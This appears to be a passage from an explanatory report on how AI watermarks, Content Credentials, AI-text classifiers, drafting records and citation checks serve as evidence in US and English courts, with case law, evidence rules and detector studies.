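The final text might look the same if the lawyer had rewritten it to hide the use of Claude, so evidence of the purpose would have to come from elsewhere, such as emails, a record of using a removal tool, or earlier versions of the brief. If the earlier versions show the lawyer reordering the argument and adding authorities, they suggest redrafting. They suggest an attempt to hide Claude's use if the lawyer replaced half the adjectives with synonyms minutes before filing.

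## Offering or contesting watermark evidence in court

No court seems to have admitted or ordered a watermark test. In early September 2026, Ramirez found no judge who had run a detector on a filing, and there seems to have been no ruling on such a test by early December. Lawyers who offer or contest a test result therefore have to argue from the general rules on expert and machine evidence.

A positive result may affect a case before anyone offers it as evidence. As Holland & Hart suggest, it could prompt a judge to check whether the lawyer complied with a disclosure rule. The lawyer in the running example may then have to explain under oath where the 1,000 words came from, and that explanation would matter more than the watermark score.

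### Disputes about where a text came from

A watermark could be most useful for exposing a forged document, because it can contradict the date on the document. Claude's text carried no watermark before August 2026. If a letter dated 2019 tests positive and the test is right, Claude chose some of the letter's words in August 2026 or later. The letter could still be genuine if someone had Claude translate it or clean up a bad scan, so the court should ask for the original. The tester should also test other letters that the same person undoubtedly wrote before August 2026. If those test positive too, the detector is probably flagging the writer's stock phrases.

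Dykema's *Did Anthropic Just Make It Easier To Detect AI-Generated Content?* (2026), a law firm's video briefing, lists several other disputes. Defendants in copyright cases may try to prove that AI generated the text they copied, and that copyright therefore doesn't protect it. A positive watermark result would help them only a little, since a plaintiff who wrote an article and had Claude tighten it could get the same result. Defendants would need to find out how the plaintiff worked, perhaps through discovery. A New York magistrate judge has ordered publishers suing the AI company Cohere to hand over their newsroom policies on AI, according to Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*.

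Dykema also predicts that arguments over a client's no-AI clause will be about facts and statistics instead of credibility, but this is only partly right. If a memo tests positive and the lawyer replies that the marked paragraphs came from the client's own email, the court still has to decide whom to believe.

Statistics are more useful in company acquisitions, because the buyer of a content library cares more about the whole collection than any one article. Suppose a buyer tests 1,000 articles with a detector that finds 70% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones, and gets 217 hits. The estimated share of marked articles is (21.7% − 1%) / (70% − 1%), or 30%. If the error rates are right, the buyer can rely on that estimate without knowing which hits are false.

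The wording of a witness statement can itself be an issue, because English civil procedure requires the statement to be in the witness's own words if practicable. A positive watermark result on a long statement would give the other side good reason to ask who put it into Claude and what the witness had originally said. But lawyers have long drafted witness statements, so the watermark alone doesn't show that the account isn't the witness's own.

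### Authentication and reliability

A party that offers a detector's report in a US federal court must authenticate it under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that the report is what the party says it is, in this case the output of Anthropic's detector for the disputed text. A digital signature on the report should make this easy to show.

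The detector's accuracy is a separate question from the report's origin, and courts sometimes confuse the two. *Texas Law Review*'s online essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines 19 federal opinions on a provision that lets a party authenticate evidence by showing that a process "produces an accurate result". In one, a New York court refused to rule in advance that spreadsheets of encrypted messages were admissible, because nothing in the government's certificate established their origins or reliability. A lawyer seeking a certificate from Anthropic should therefore ask that it cover both the report's origin and the detector's accuracy.

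Rule 902(13) lets a party authenticate a machine's output with a certificate instead of a live witness, but the other side can still object that the output is unreliable.

Reliability comes under Rule 702, which governs expert testimony. The party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Testimony that only repeats what a detector reported must meet the same requirements.

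#### A witness who only pressed the button

The law is less clear if a party calls no expert. A paralegal might testify that she ran the brief through a watermark detector and the screen showed it was marked. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents ordinary witnesses from reporting an AI's output, according to an article abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He would treat such reports as hearsay, which would exclude some but not all of them.

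The federal judiciary's evidence committee tried another solution in August 2025, when it published a draft Rule 707 that would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. The comments were mixed, and in May 2026 the committee decided not to go ahead for the time being. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, by its chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), set out a revised draft that would require notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert. The rule can't take effect before December 2029, according to the *Texas Law Review* essay, and may never do so. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

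The revision also makes it less certain that the rule would cover a watermark detector. The committee replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions. A trained detector, such as the Bayesian one for SynthID-Text, probably fits that definition, but one that only averages scores may not, because it is closer to a calculator. Until a court or the committee settles this, a lawyer who wants to rely on a positive result would be wise to call an expert anyway.

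Criminal cases add a constitutional problem. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert violated a defendant's right to confront witnesses by telling the jury what an absent analyst had reported. Furman writes that most lower courts seem to read the decision as also barring experts from relying on such reports. A prosecutor whose evidence includes a written analysis by an Anthropic employee will therefore probably have to call that employee to testify.

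#### Claims that a document is fake

The committee is also working on a Rule 901(c) to cover text and other evidence that generative AI may have fabricated. A party who called a document fake would first have to offer enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party relying on the document would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than for ordinary authentication.

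A watermark hit could be part of the first step, but it should rarely be enough alone. If a manager has Claude draft a letter, then signs and sends it, the letter is genuine. The hit becomes evidence of fabrication only when combined with something else, such as a date on the letter from before the watermark existed or a supposed author who denies writing it. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists eight kinds of supporting evidence that the committee's reporter has suggested, from inconsistent timestamps to a missing original file. The list includes the party's known use of AI tools but not watermarks.

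### The Daubert factors and a secret key

Judges assess expert methods under Rule 702 using factors from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. They consider whether the method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, what standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. Judges apply these factors flexibly, so a method needn't satisfy all five.

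Anyone can easily test watermark detection in general by marking an open model's text with their own key and counting the detector's mistakes. The results are weak evidence of how accurate Anthropic's detector is, because its key, settings and threshold are secret. A party can test that detector without having the key, but only with Anthropic's cooperation.

For example, the parties could collect 300 briefs filed before August 2026, which can't contain Claude's watermark, mix in the disputed brief, and have Anthropic test them all without knowing which one is disputed. If none of the 300 tested positive, the parties could be 95% confident that the false positive rate on such briefs was no higher than about 1%. To show with the same confidence that it was no higher than 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 clean results. The briefs should come from many firms, because shared boilerplate would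 make the results less independent. Adding texts that Claude is known to have written would show how often the detector misses the watermark.

Peer review also supports the general method better than the particular detector. An expert who cites the *Nature* paper on SynthID-Text is giving evidence about a test closely related to the one Anthropic ran, but not about that test itself.

The biggest weakness is that Anthropic has published no error rate. Even a published rate wouldn't be enough if it were measured on general web text, since one SynthID-Text detector with an advertised rate of 1% flagged about a fifth of court opinions. Rule 707 isn't in force, but Furman's draft note to it gives judges a useful list of considerations, including whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether independent bodies have evaluated it, and whether the opponent has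 access to it.

Experts have no agreed procedure for testing a legal document for a watermark, so one may test the whole brief and another only the argument. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, told the evidence committee in October that each company runs its own watermarking system and that no universal check exists.

Whether watermark detection is generally accepted depends on how a judge frames the question. Computer scientists accept that someone who holds the key can detect a statistical watermark in enough suitable text, but forensic examiners have no similarly accepted practice of using such results to decide who wrote a document. The framing matters most in states such as New York, whose courts still follow the older *Frye* test and look mainly at general acceptance.

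A court should therefore find it easier to accept testimony that keyed watermarks work than testimony that a particular brief contains one. Testimony about a particular brief could become admissible quite quickly if Anthropic published error rates for legal text and let an outside laboratory check them.

#### When the model's maker is the witness

Anthropic will usually have no stake in who wins a lawsuit, which makes it more neutral than an expert paid by one side. But it has an interest in its detector's reputation, and it is the only company that can check the detector's result.

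Anthropic may also not want to testify. Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can cancel or limit a subpoena that would reveal a trade secret or require opinions from an expert whom neither side hired. A request for the watermark key would therefore probably fail, and publishing the key would damage the watermark for everyone else. A party has a much better chance if it asks for the score, the threshold, the detector's version and the validation results, under a protective order if necessary. If Anthropic says only that the detector found a watermark and won't explain the result, the judge has good grounds to exclude it.

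### A study of forensic readiness

In July 2026 Tamim and Khan, two computer scientists at Northern University Bangladesh, tested three watermarks against courtroom standards and found that none was ready. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* covers the green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a variant called Unigram that keeps the same green list throughout a text, and an open-source implementation of SynthID-Text.

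They gave a small model 15 prompts for each method and generated two texts from each prompt, which made 30 marked texts per method. A second small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, then tried to paraphrase each text 15 times. (For the two green-list methods, the same model had also written the texts.) The researchers kept only paraphrases that stayed close in meaning, changed enough of the wording and were neither much shorter nor much longer than the original. That left 846. As controls, they used paraphrases of unmarked human writing:

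| | Green list | Unigram | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked texts missed before any paraphrase | 21 of 30 (70%) | 25 of 30 (83%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Valid paraphrases | 304 | 306 | 236 |
| Paraphrases of detected texts that were no longer detected | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 (98.3%) |
| Paraphrased human texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 (5.4%) |

Tamim and Khan concluded that all three methods pass the *Daubert* factors on testing and peer review, fail those on error rates and standards, and partly satisfy general acceptance. They also scored each method out of 60 for forensic readiness. Unigram scored highest, at 40, which counts as "conditionally" ready on their scale, although it missed more marked texts than either of the others. They acknowledge that this result shows the limits of a points system.

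Tamim and Khan's miss rates are far higher than those in other research. They cite a larger study, by Liang and colleagues, in which a detector found 99.8% of unedited SynthID-Text output. The main reason is probably that Tamim and Khan's texts were only 50 tokens long, about 38 words. A text that short needs at least 40 green tokens to reach a z-score of 4. The EU's Code of Practice doesn't require a watermark in text of 200 tokens or fewer.

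All 24 texts that SynthID-Text "missed" scored between 0.47 and 0.53, which the software reports as "uncertain" rather than negative. Nearly all the detected texts that lost their positive result after paraphrasing also moved to "uncertain". Moving the threshold by 10% changed 93.6% of the verdicts, which the researchers consider a serious weakness. But all the scores lay between about 0.49 and 0.56, so moving a threshold of 0.50 by 0.05 takes it past most of them, and a change that large would make almost any test look unstable.

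The figures of 98.3% to 100% also rest on few original texts. Before paraphrasing, the detectors found only nine green-list texts, five Unigram texts and six SynthID-Text texts, so the 200 paraphrases in that row are repeated rewrites of 20 texts. The researchers ran everything twice and got identical output, which shows that a detector gives the same text the same score each time but adds no evidence about accuracy.

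The false positives deserve more attention because a false accusation does the most harm. The detector flagged ten of 184 controls, but the sample is small, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to nearly 10%. An AI model had also reworded the controls, so the test didn't measure how often the detector flags writing that no AI has touched. Still, one of the flagged controls was a standard typing-test sentence. It would be reckless to accuse anyone based on this detector's result for a 50-token passage.

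None of these results come from Claude's deployed detector. Tamim and Khan tested small models and an open implementation, and they say they can't draw conclusions even about Google's own system. Their study is therefore weak evidence about what Anthropic's detector would find in a 3,000-word brief, but it is good evidence that citing a watermark's name and a *Nature* paper doesn't establish the error rate of a particular setup.

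Paraphrasing a text creates a new document and leaves the result for the original as strong or as weak as before, so their opening example also proves less than they think. In it, a prosecutor offers a text with a positive result, the defence paraphrases it, the mark disappears, and the prosecution's evidence has "evaporated". But a fingerprint on a glass remains evidence after someone shows that a cloth could have wiped it off, and the same is true of the original result. Easy removal makes negative results unreliable, but to attack a positive one, the defence needs evidence of false positives, spoofing or an innocent source for the marked words.

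### Expert evidence in England

English civil courts admit expert evidence only with permission and only as far as the case reasonably requires. An expert's report must state who carried out any test it relies on, what that person's qualifications are, and whether the expert supervised the test. An expert who sent a brief to Anthropic for testing would have to say that the company ran the test and that nobody outside it could supervise the work.

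The court can also make the two sides share one expert. This suits watermark evidence, since two rival experts would have to send their texts to the same detector anyway. Civil judges usually sit without a jury, so they may be more willing than an American court to hear doubtful evidence and give it little weight. In criminal cases, practice directions list factors similar to those in *Daubert*, including the validity of the method and its margin of uncertainty. Edwards expects watermark disputes to create a lot of work for forensic experts and a lot of confusion among lower-level judges, who have no forensics budget or training.

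#### When the expert's own report tests positive

An expert may also have used Claude to write a report. The Academy of Experts' *AI Watermarking and Expert Evidence* distinguishes the origin of the words from the origin of the opinion. A watermark can be evidence that Claude processed the words, but it can't show who examined the evidence, did the calculations or reached the conclusion.

The Academy describes four ways an expert might use AI: to check spelling and grammar, to improve the structure or expression of a finished report, to turn the expert's analysis into prose, or to analyse the evidence and help form the opinion. Only the fourth directly threatens the independence of the opinion, though the third can do so if Claude adds reasoning that the expert hadn't supplied. A strong detection result is unlikely to come from spelling and grammar checks alone, because a few corrections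 rarely leave a detectable watermark.

The Academy's suggested question for cross-examination is "Precisely how did you use it?" Suppose an accountant values a business at $4 million in a report that tests positive for a watermark. Counsel should ask who chose the comparable companies and the discount rate, and whether the accountant had reached the figure before opening Claude. An accountant with dated spreadsheets can answer easily, but one who can't explain the discount rate has a serious problem even if the report contains no watermark.

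### Questions for a watermark expert

The side offering a positive result should have its expert state the finding narrowly: "Claude probably chose a substantial number of the words in this passage." An expert who says that Claude wrote the brief will be easy to cross-examine. The expert should also keep an untouched copy of the file, record the exact text entered into the detector and disclose every test, including the negative ones.

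The other side can use these questions to find the weak points:

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Who chose the text you tested, and did you remove quotations and standard clauses? | Someone else may have used Claude to write them. |
| How many passages did you test? | At a false positive rate of 1%, 20 separate tests of unmarked passages have an 18% chance of producing at least one hit. |
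| What was the score, and what was the threshold? | A bare "yes" can hide a result that barely passed. |
| On what kind of unmarked documents did the provider measure the error rate? | A rate for web pages may not hold for briefs. |
| Can our expert repeat the test and run control documents? | Without access, the other side has to trust the provider. |
| Could Claude have produced this score by editing a human draft? | If it changed enough words, the honest answer is yes. |

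A party may instead offer a negative result, perhaps to show that a disputed memo is an employee's own work. Its opponent should ask how often the detector misses watermarked text of that length after ordinary editing, and which other companies' watermarks the expert tested for. The expert should also be able to say whether the text could have come from a model whose output wasn't yet watermarked.

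### How removal tools help both sides

One side can offer the use of a watermark remover as evidence of concealment. Edwards expects the other side's lawyers to point out that removers exist and question whether watermarks prove anything.

Proof that someone used a watermark remover makes a negative detector result much weaker evidence that the original text was unmarked. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that a memo contained marked text from Claude, and the detector flags 70% of marked texts and 1% of unmarked ones. A negative result lowers that probability to 23%. If the author first ran the memo through a rewriting tool, and the detector flags only 10% of marked texts after rewording, a negative result lowers it only to 48%.

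Using a remover is also evidence of what the author wanted to hide, but the opponent has to connect it to the document. A visit to a remover's website in the browser history doesn't prove that anyone pasted the document into it. Using the tool also doesn't prove that Claude wrote the text, since a nervous author might use one after a grammar check. If a party destroyed the only original by rewording it, a federal court can tell the jury to presume that the lost version was unfavourable to that party, but only if the court finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of it.

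The mere existence of watermark removers is a much weaker argument. It gives no reason to doubt a positive result, because a remover is meant to erase marks. It is a legitimate argument against a negative result if an expert can say how often rewording defeats the detector.

A judge may stop a lawyer from suggesting to a jury that no test of any text can be trusted. Furman's report cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that excluded a demonstration of how easily a text message can be faked. The defence had not connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. A lawyer who wants to demonstrate a watermark remover in court should therefore have some evidence that a person with access to the document used one.

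## Checks on a document besides the watermark

Although opposing counsel can't run Anthropic's detector on the lawyer's brief, they can put the brief through a commercial classifier in minutes, look up every case it cites, and ask the court to order the lawyer to hand over drafts. They can also check any attached charts or photographs for Content Credentials.

### Content Credentials

According to Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, Claude adds a small signed note called a Content Credential to a file's metadata when it produces, for example, a .png chart.

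The signature depends on a hash, a short number that software calculates from the file's contents and that changes if the contents change. The software puts the hash in the note and signs the note with a private key. A checking program recalculates the hash and tests the signature against the signer's public certificate. If someone has changed the file, the hashes no longer match, and if someone has rewritten the note, the signature fails. Any lawyer can run this check because it requires only the public certificate and no statistics.

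A valid signature shows who signed the note and that nobody has changed the file since, but the note may still be misleading. Fortune (2025), reporting on the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, repeats a warning that much depends on the discretion of whoever attaches the credential. Claude's note means only that Claude may have made or processed the file. If a paralegal has Claude crop a genuine accident photograph, the result may carry the same kind of note as a diagram Claude drew.

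The credential is attached to the file, so copying the text or taking a screenshot of a chart leaves it behind. A missing credential is therefore very weak evidence that no AI was involved, and credentials can't help anyone who has only the text of the brief. They are more useful for exhibits. If an expert claims to have drawn a chart by hand, opposing counsel should ask for the original image file, because the copy in the PDF may have lost its metadata.

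#### The privacy objection

The human rights group WITNESS warns that a record of the tool used to make a file can also identify the person who used it. Its July 2026 report, *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, uses invented scenarios to show how. In one, which Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes at length, a documentary filmmaker gives her name, email address and country when she installs her editing software. By default, the software adds her account details to every file she exports. When she later tries to send a clip of a labour dispute anonymously to a press freedom group, the file includes her name.

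The name comes from the CAWG Identity Assertion, an optional addition to the standard. IPTC, a technical standards body for the news media, describes it as building on C2PA. C2PA itself doesn't require the filmmaker to identify herself. WITNESS complains that she didn't know about the setting, which was in an advanced menu she had never opened.

Checking a credential can also leave a record, because some programs contact an outside server, which may log who checked which file, when and from where. A law firm that checks a leaked photograph this way could reveal its interest in the photograph before filing anything.

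The objection doesn't apply to Claude's credentials as Anthropic describes them, because they contain no information that identifies the user and Anthropic's checker runs in the browser without uploading the file. WITNESS doesn't oppose the technology. Its *Trustworthy by Design* describes the report's launch, where the presenter called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust". But given the filmmaker's story, a lawyer who represents a whistleblower should inspect the metadata before passing on a copy of the client's file, and should keep the original untouched because its metadata may be evidence.

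### AI-text classifiers

A classifier estimates how closely a text resembles AI writing. Its developers train it on many texts they know were written by people or by AI, and it learns which features distinguish the two. It needs no watermark key, it can flag text from ChatGPT or an open model as well as from Claude, and anyone can buy access. However, it relies on features that nobody put in the text deliberately. Some people write like AI models, and AI models can learn to write in other styles.

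A classifier's score can be hard to interpret. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) points out that "98% AI-generated" could mean the probability that AI wrote the text, the probability that the writer used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks like AI writing. Schnell also distinguishes three tasks: judging how machine-like a text is, working out which process produced it, and certifying that a particular person wrote it. A classifier does the first, while courts usually want the second or third.

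#### How often classifiers are wrong

The best commercial classifiers do well on ordinary prose. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial classifiers and one open-source program on a large collection of human and AI texts. Pangram had false positive and false negative rates near zero, and it was the only one that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing much of its ability to detect AI text. It also remained mostly accurate on passages of under 50 words and on text from "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI prose to evade detection.

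Documents that mix human and AI writing are harder to check. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed, so any hit was almost certainly false. Both programs very rarely labeled these essays "AI". False positives increased when "mixed" labels were also counted, and for Pangram they increased a lot. The correct label for the lawyer's brief is "mixed", which is one of the less reliable results.

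Ordinary editing can change the score as well. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran 13 classifiers on 135,389 academic manuscripts before and after editing by a professional service. Some classifiers gave the edited versions lower AI scores, and others gave them higher ones. A partner who tidies an associate's English could therefore raise or lower the brief's score.

Older tools did far worse than Pangram. Schnell describes a test in which seven of them wrongly flagged as AI-written an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by people whose first language wasn't English. After the researchers used AI to revise the essays, the rate fell to 11.6%. A lawyer who receives a score should therefore ask which program it came from.

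Even Pangram can do badly on specialised writing. In *SnapJudge* (2026), Pangram 4 detected only 32% of AI-written mathematical proofs. Legal argument is closer to ordinary prose than a proof is, but it has its own set phrases. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports false positives on formulaic academic writing and poor results on short passages and AI text edited by a person. Parts of the brief could easily be short or edited in this way.

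#### Tests on court filings

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 1,600 federal civil complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. They counted a complaint as flagged if Pangram gave any probability above zero that AI had generated the text. Of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, one was flagged. The share flagged was 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026.

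Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* correctly objects that the benchmark the study relies on, by Jabarian and Imas, didn't test legal text. But the study did run Pangram on 800 older complaints, and it flagged only one, which would be unlikely if its false positive rate were much above 0.7%. A stronger objection is that the study can't show how many AI-written complaints Pangram missed. Shah and Levy also acknowledge that their archive contains too few filings by people without lawyers. Georgetown Law worries particularly about false accusations against people in that group who aren't native English speakers.

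In a larger study, Stanford researchers examined 127,518 complaints from four county courts in California and Oklahoma, according to Brinsa. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, depending on its settings. The researchers blame the narrow vocabulary and repeated boilerplate of legal writing, which give a detector less information to use. Pangram and another classifier, EditLens, either failed to detect AI text automatically or needed extensive tuning.

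The researchers then calibrated the detectors on filings with hallucinated citations, where they could be confident that someone had used AI. With this method, they found signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 Santa Clara complaints they examined. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) gives a similar figure for San Francisco and notes that both figures exclude debt collection cases. The method may miss careful AI users, because people who cite invented cases probably edit their drafts less than other users do.

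*The New Pro Se* (2026) also found a weaker signal in boilerplate. It scored complaints on features such as variation in sentence length and the frequency of words that are more common in AI text. After generative AI became public, the net increase in flagged complaints was 13.9% for complaints written freely but only 4.3% for those on standard forms. The study says it doesn't try to prove that any individual used AI. An estimate for thousands of filings can be sound even if many of the individual labels are wrong, so it doesn't show that the label on an accused lawyer's brief is correct.

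Court judgments have been studied less. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) mentions an informal analysis of federal court opinions, but there seems to be no careful published test of how often classifiers wrongly flag judges' writing as AI-generated.

Pangram's *AI detection for law firms* advertises accuracy above 99.98% and says the company has tuned the program to avoid false alarms on legal boilerplate. These are the vendor's own claims, and the page cites no test on briefs or contracts. The company also tells law firms to treat a result as "a probabilistic signal, not dispositive proof", which is a better guide than the advertised accuracy.

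#### Prosecutors who filed Pangram results

In the autumn of 2026, federal prosecutors in a Texas voter fraud case ran several defence filings through the AI detector Pangram and filed the results as exhibits. Koebler (2026), in *The Department of Justice Is Using AI Detector Pangram Against Defense Attorneys*, reports that the results were mixed. The prosecutors argued that most of the text Pangram hadn't flagged consisted of quotations, and that they shouldn't have to respond in substance to partly AI-generated briefs.

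The local rules required lawyers to disclose AI use, and the defence had already stated in some of the filings that an AI tool had helped prepare portions of them, so Pangram added little for those filings. Judge Mark Pittman criticised the defence lawyers for "superficially persuasive but fundamentally meritless arguments" that he thought AI had clearly generated. But an argument is equally meritless if a person wrote it, and the usual way to show that it lacks merit is to answer it. Two of the defence lawyers told Koebler that they had felt forced to use AI because of a health emergency.

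A classifier and a watermark test may also disagree about the lawyer's brief. If Pangram flags the 1,000 words and Anthropic's detector finds nothing, the two results alone can't show whether the passage came from another company's model, is Claude text with too little of the watermark left, or was wrongly flagged by Pangram.

### Drafting records

Drafting records are usually the best evidence of what the AI did. Suppose the version history of the brief shows 1,000 words appearing at once, followed by changes to six sentences over the next hour. That fits the lawyer's account of pasting in a passage and editing it lightly. The saved prompt would show whether the lawyer asked Claude to find ways to distinguish the other side's cases, or supplied the distinctions in notes and asked only for readable paragraphs. Claude's text could have the same watermark score either way.

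Review notes can provide evidence that someone checked a document, which no detector can do. For example, a note might record that an associate read all four cited cases on Tuesday evening, and list the page numbers.

These records can also mislead. Someone who retypes Claude's answer from a second screen creates a version history that looks like original composition. Software may save versions only at intervals or delete old chats automatically, so a gap may be innocent. A review note may be false or written after the dispute began. Comparing records from separate systems helps. The vendor's log, the document's history and the billing entry for the same afternoon should roughly agree, and falsifying all three would be difficult.

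### Whether an opponent can get the prompts

Records that protect a lawyer may also help the other side. The leading warning is *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), in which a federal judge in New York ruled on a question that, as far as the judge knew, no American court had answered.

Bradley Heppner, a company executive, learned that he was the target of a fraud investigation and used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. FBI agents later searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers argued that attorney-client privilege and the work product doctrine protected the documents, but Judge Rakoff rejected both arguments.

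Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Claude isn't a lawyer, which Rakoff thought was enough to defeat the claim. The exchanges weren't confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train Claude on users' data and to disclose that data to third parties, including regulators. It was less clear whether the exchanges were for the purpose of legal advice. Heppner said he meant to discuss the results with his lawyers, but they hadn't told him to use Claude. If they had, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent.

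Sending the reports to his lawyers afterwards couldn't make them privileged. Heppner had also typed information he had learned from his lawyers into Claude, and Rakoff held that this waived any privilege in it.

The work product doctrine protects material that lawyers or their agents prepare for litigation. Heppner had acted on his own, and the documents didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time. An earlier decision from the same court had protected material that a party prepared without a lawyer's direction. Rakoff disagreed with that decision, but other judges may follow it.

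*AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026), a note by the law firm Venable, says that Rakoff applied the ordinary rules, and that some commentators overstated the ruling by taking it to mean that using AI automatically waives privilege. The lawyer in the running example has a much better claim than Heppner did, because a lawyer wrote the prompts for litigation and they may reveal how that lawyer thinks about the case. A firm is also in a stronger position on confidentiality if its contract with the vendor forbids training on its data and limits disclosure, though Rakoff did not decide either point in *Heppner*.

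In federal civil cases, a court can still order a party to hand over factual work product if the opponent has a substantial need for it and can't easily get the equivalent elsewhere. A lawyer who offers some prompts to prove careful work may also have to produce related ones, including any that look careless.

It is better for a firm to keep its record of checking separate from its discussion of strategy than to keep no records. An opponent would learn almost nothing about the lawyer's plans from a note such as "Read the full opinion, quotation on page 412 correct". Without records, the firm would have none with which to answer a false accusation, and deleting chats once a dispute is likely could breach the duty to preserve evidence. Firms should also warn clients against discussing their cases with a chatbot on their own, as Heppner did.

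### Checking the substance

To find out whether the brief is right, someone has to compare it with its sources. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes five kinds of citation error. A database lookup can find two of them, a case that doesn't exist and a citation that belongs to a different case. The other three are a wrong page number, an inaccurate quotation and a real case that doesn't support the point, and finding them requires the opinion itself. The table adds two further checks, on whether the case is still good law and on the facts:

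| Step | What it can catch | How far software can help |
|---|---|---|
| Look up each citation | An invented case, or the wrong case at that citation | It can do nearly all of the work |
| Compare each quotation with the opinion | Changed words or a wrong page | It can find the words, but a person should check whose words they are |
| Read the opinion for its holding | A real case cited for something it didn't decide | It can suggest passages to read |
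| Check the case's later history | A decision that another court has overturned | A citator, a database of how later courts treated a case, can flag it |
| Compare each fact with the record | A wrong date, amount or witness | It can search the exhibits |

Some of the tools are free. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes Citation Lookup, a tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that finds one case at a time. Developers can use a related service to check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. A citation that the service can't find may still be real, so the next step is to look for it elsewhere. Good citators still require a paid subscription, though the Free Law Project is building a free one.

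Finding that a cited case exists can give false reassurance. The cases in *Leiske v. Kidd* were real, but Richard Rollo had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, according to Brinsa. Using a well-known research tool is no substitute for reading the cases either. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an October 2026 case in which someone admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

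Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, tells lawyers to presume that any AI system will invent precedents. This is a sound working habit because a lawyer can't tell in advance which citation will be invented, though it is probably too pessimistic about today's best models.

#### The steps applied to the brief

Suppose Claude's 1,000 words include this invented passage about a case the other side relies on: "The court enforced the clause because the tenant 'had ample notice'. Here, the landlord gave only three days."

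The lawyer looks up the citation and finds the right case. The quotation is exact and on the cited page, but it comes from the court's summary of the landlord's argument. Later, the court explains that it enforced the clause because the tenant had waived any objection, so the distinction in the brief fails. The lawyer then opens the exhibits and finds that the landlord's letter is dated 3 March and the deadline was 10 March, seven days later, so the brief's sentence about the timing is also wrong.

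The lawyer should also check whether the passage concedes points that the client doesn't need to concede or leaves out strong arguments from earlier filings. Hicks cites research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes made these mistakes. Software that checks citations wouldn't detect either one, and only someone who knows the client's case is likely to.

The lawyer's own 2,000 words need the same checks, although they have no watermark. They contain the facts and the main argument, where a mistake could do the most damage. The lawyer may have misremembered a date, reused a 2021 brief's citation to a case that another court has since overturned, or relied on an AI summary at the top of a search page. If the lawyer checked only the marked passage, these errors would reach the judge under the lawyer's signature.

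People without lawyers face the same task with fewer resources. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains that New York's rule on what a signature certifies binds every party, including those who represent themselves. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that these litigants lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. An opponent without a lawyer may be able to run only one of these checks easily, a free lookup, so the lawyer should expect to run the rest on both sides' briefs.
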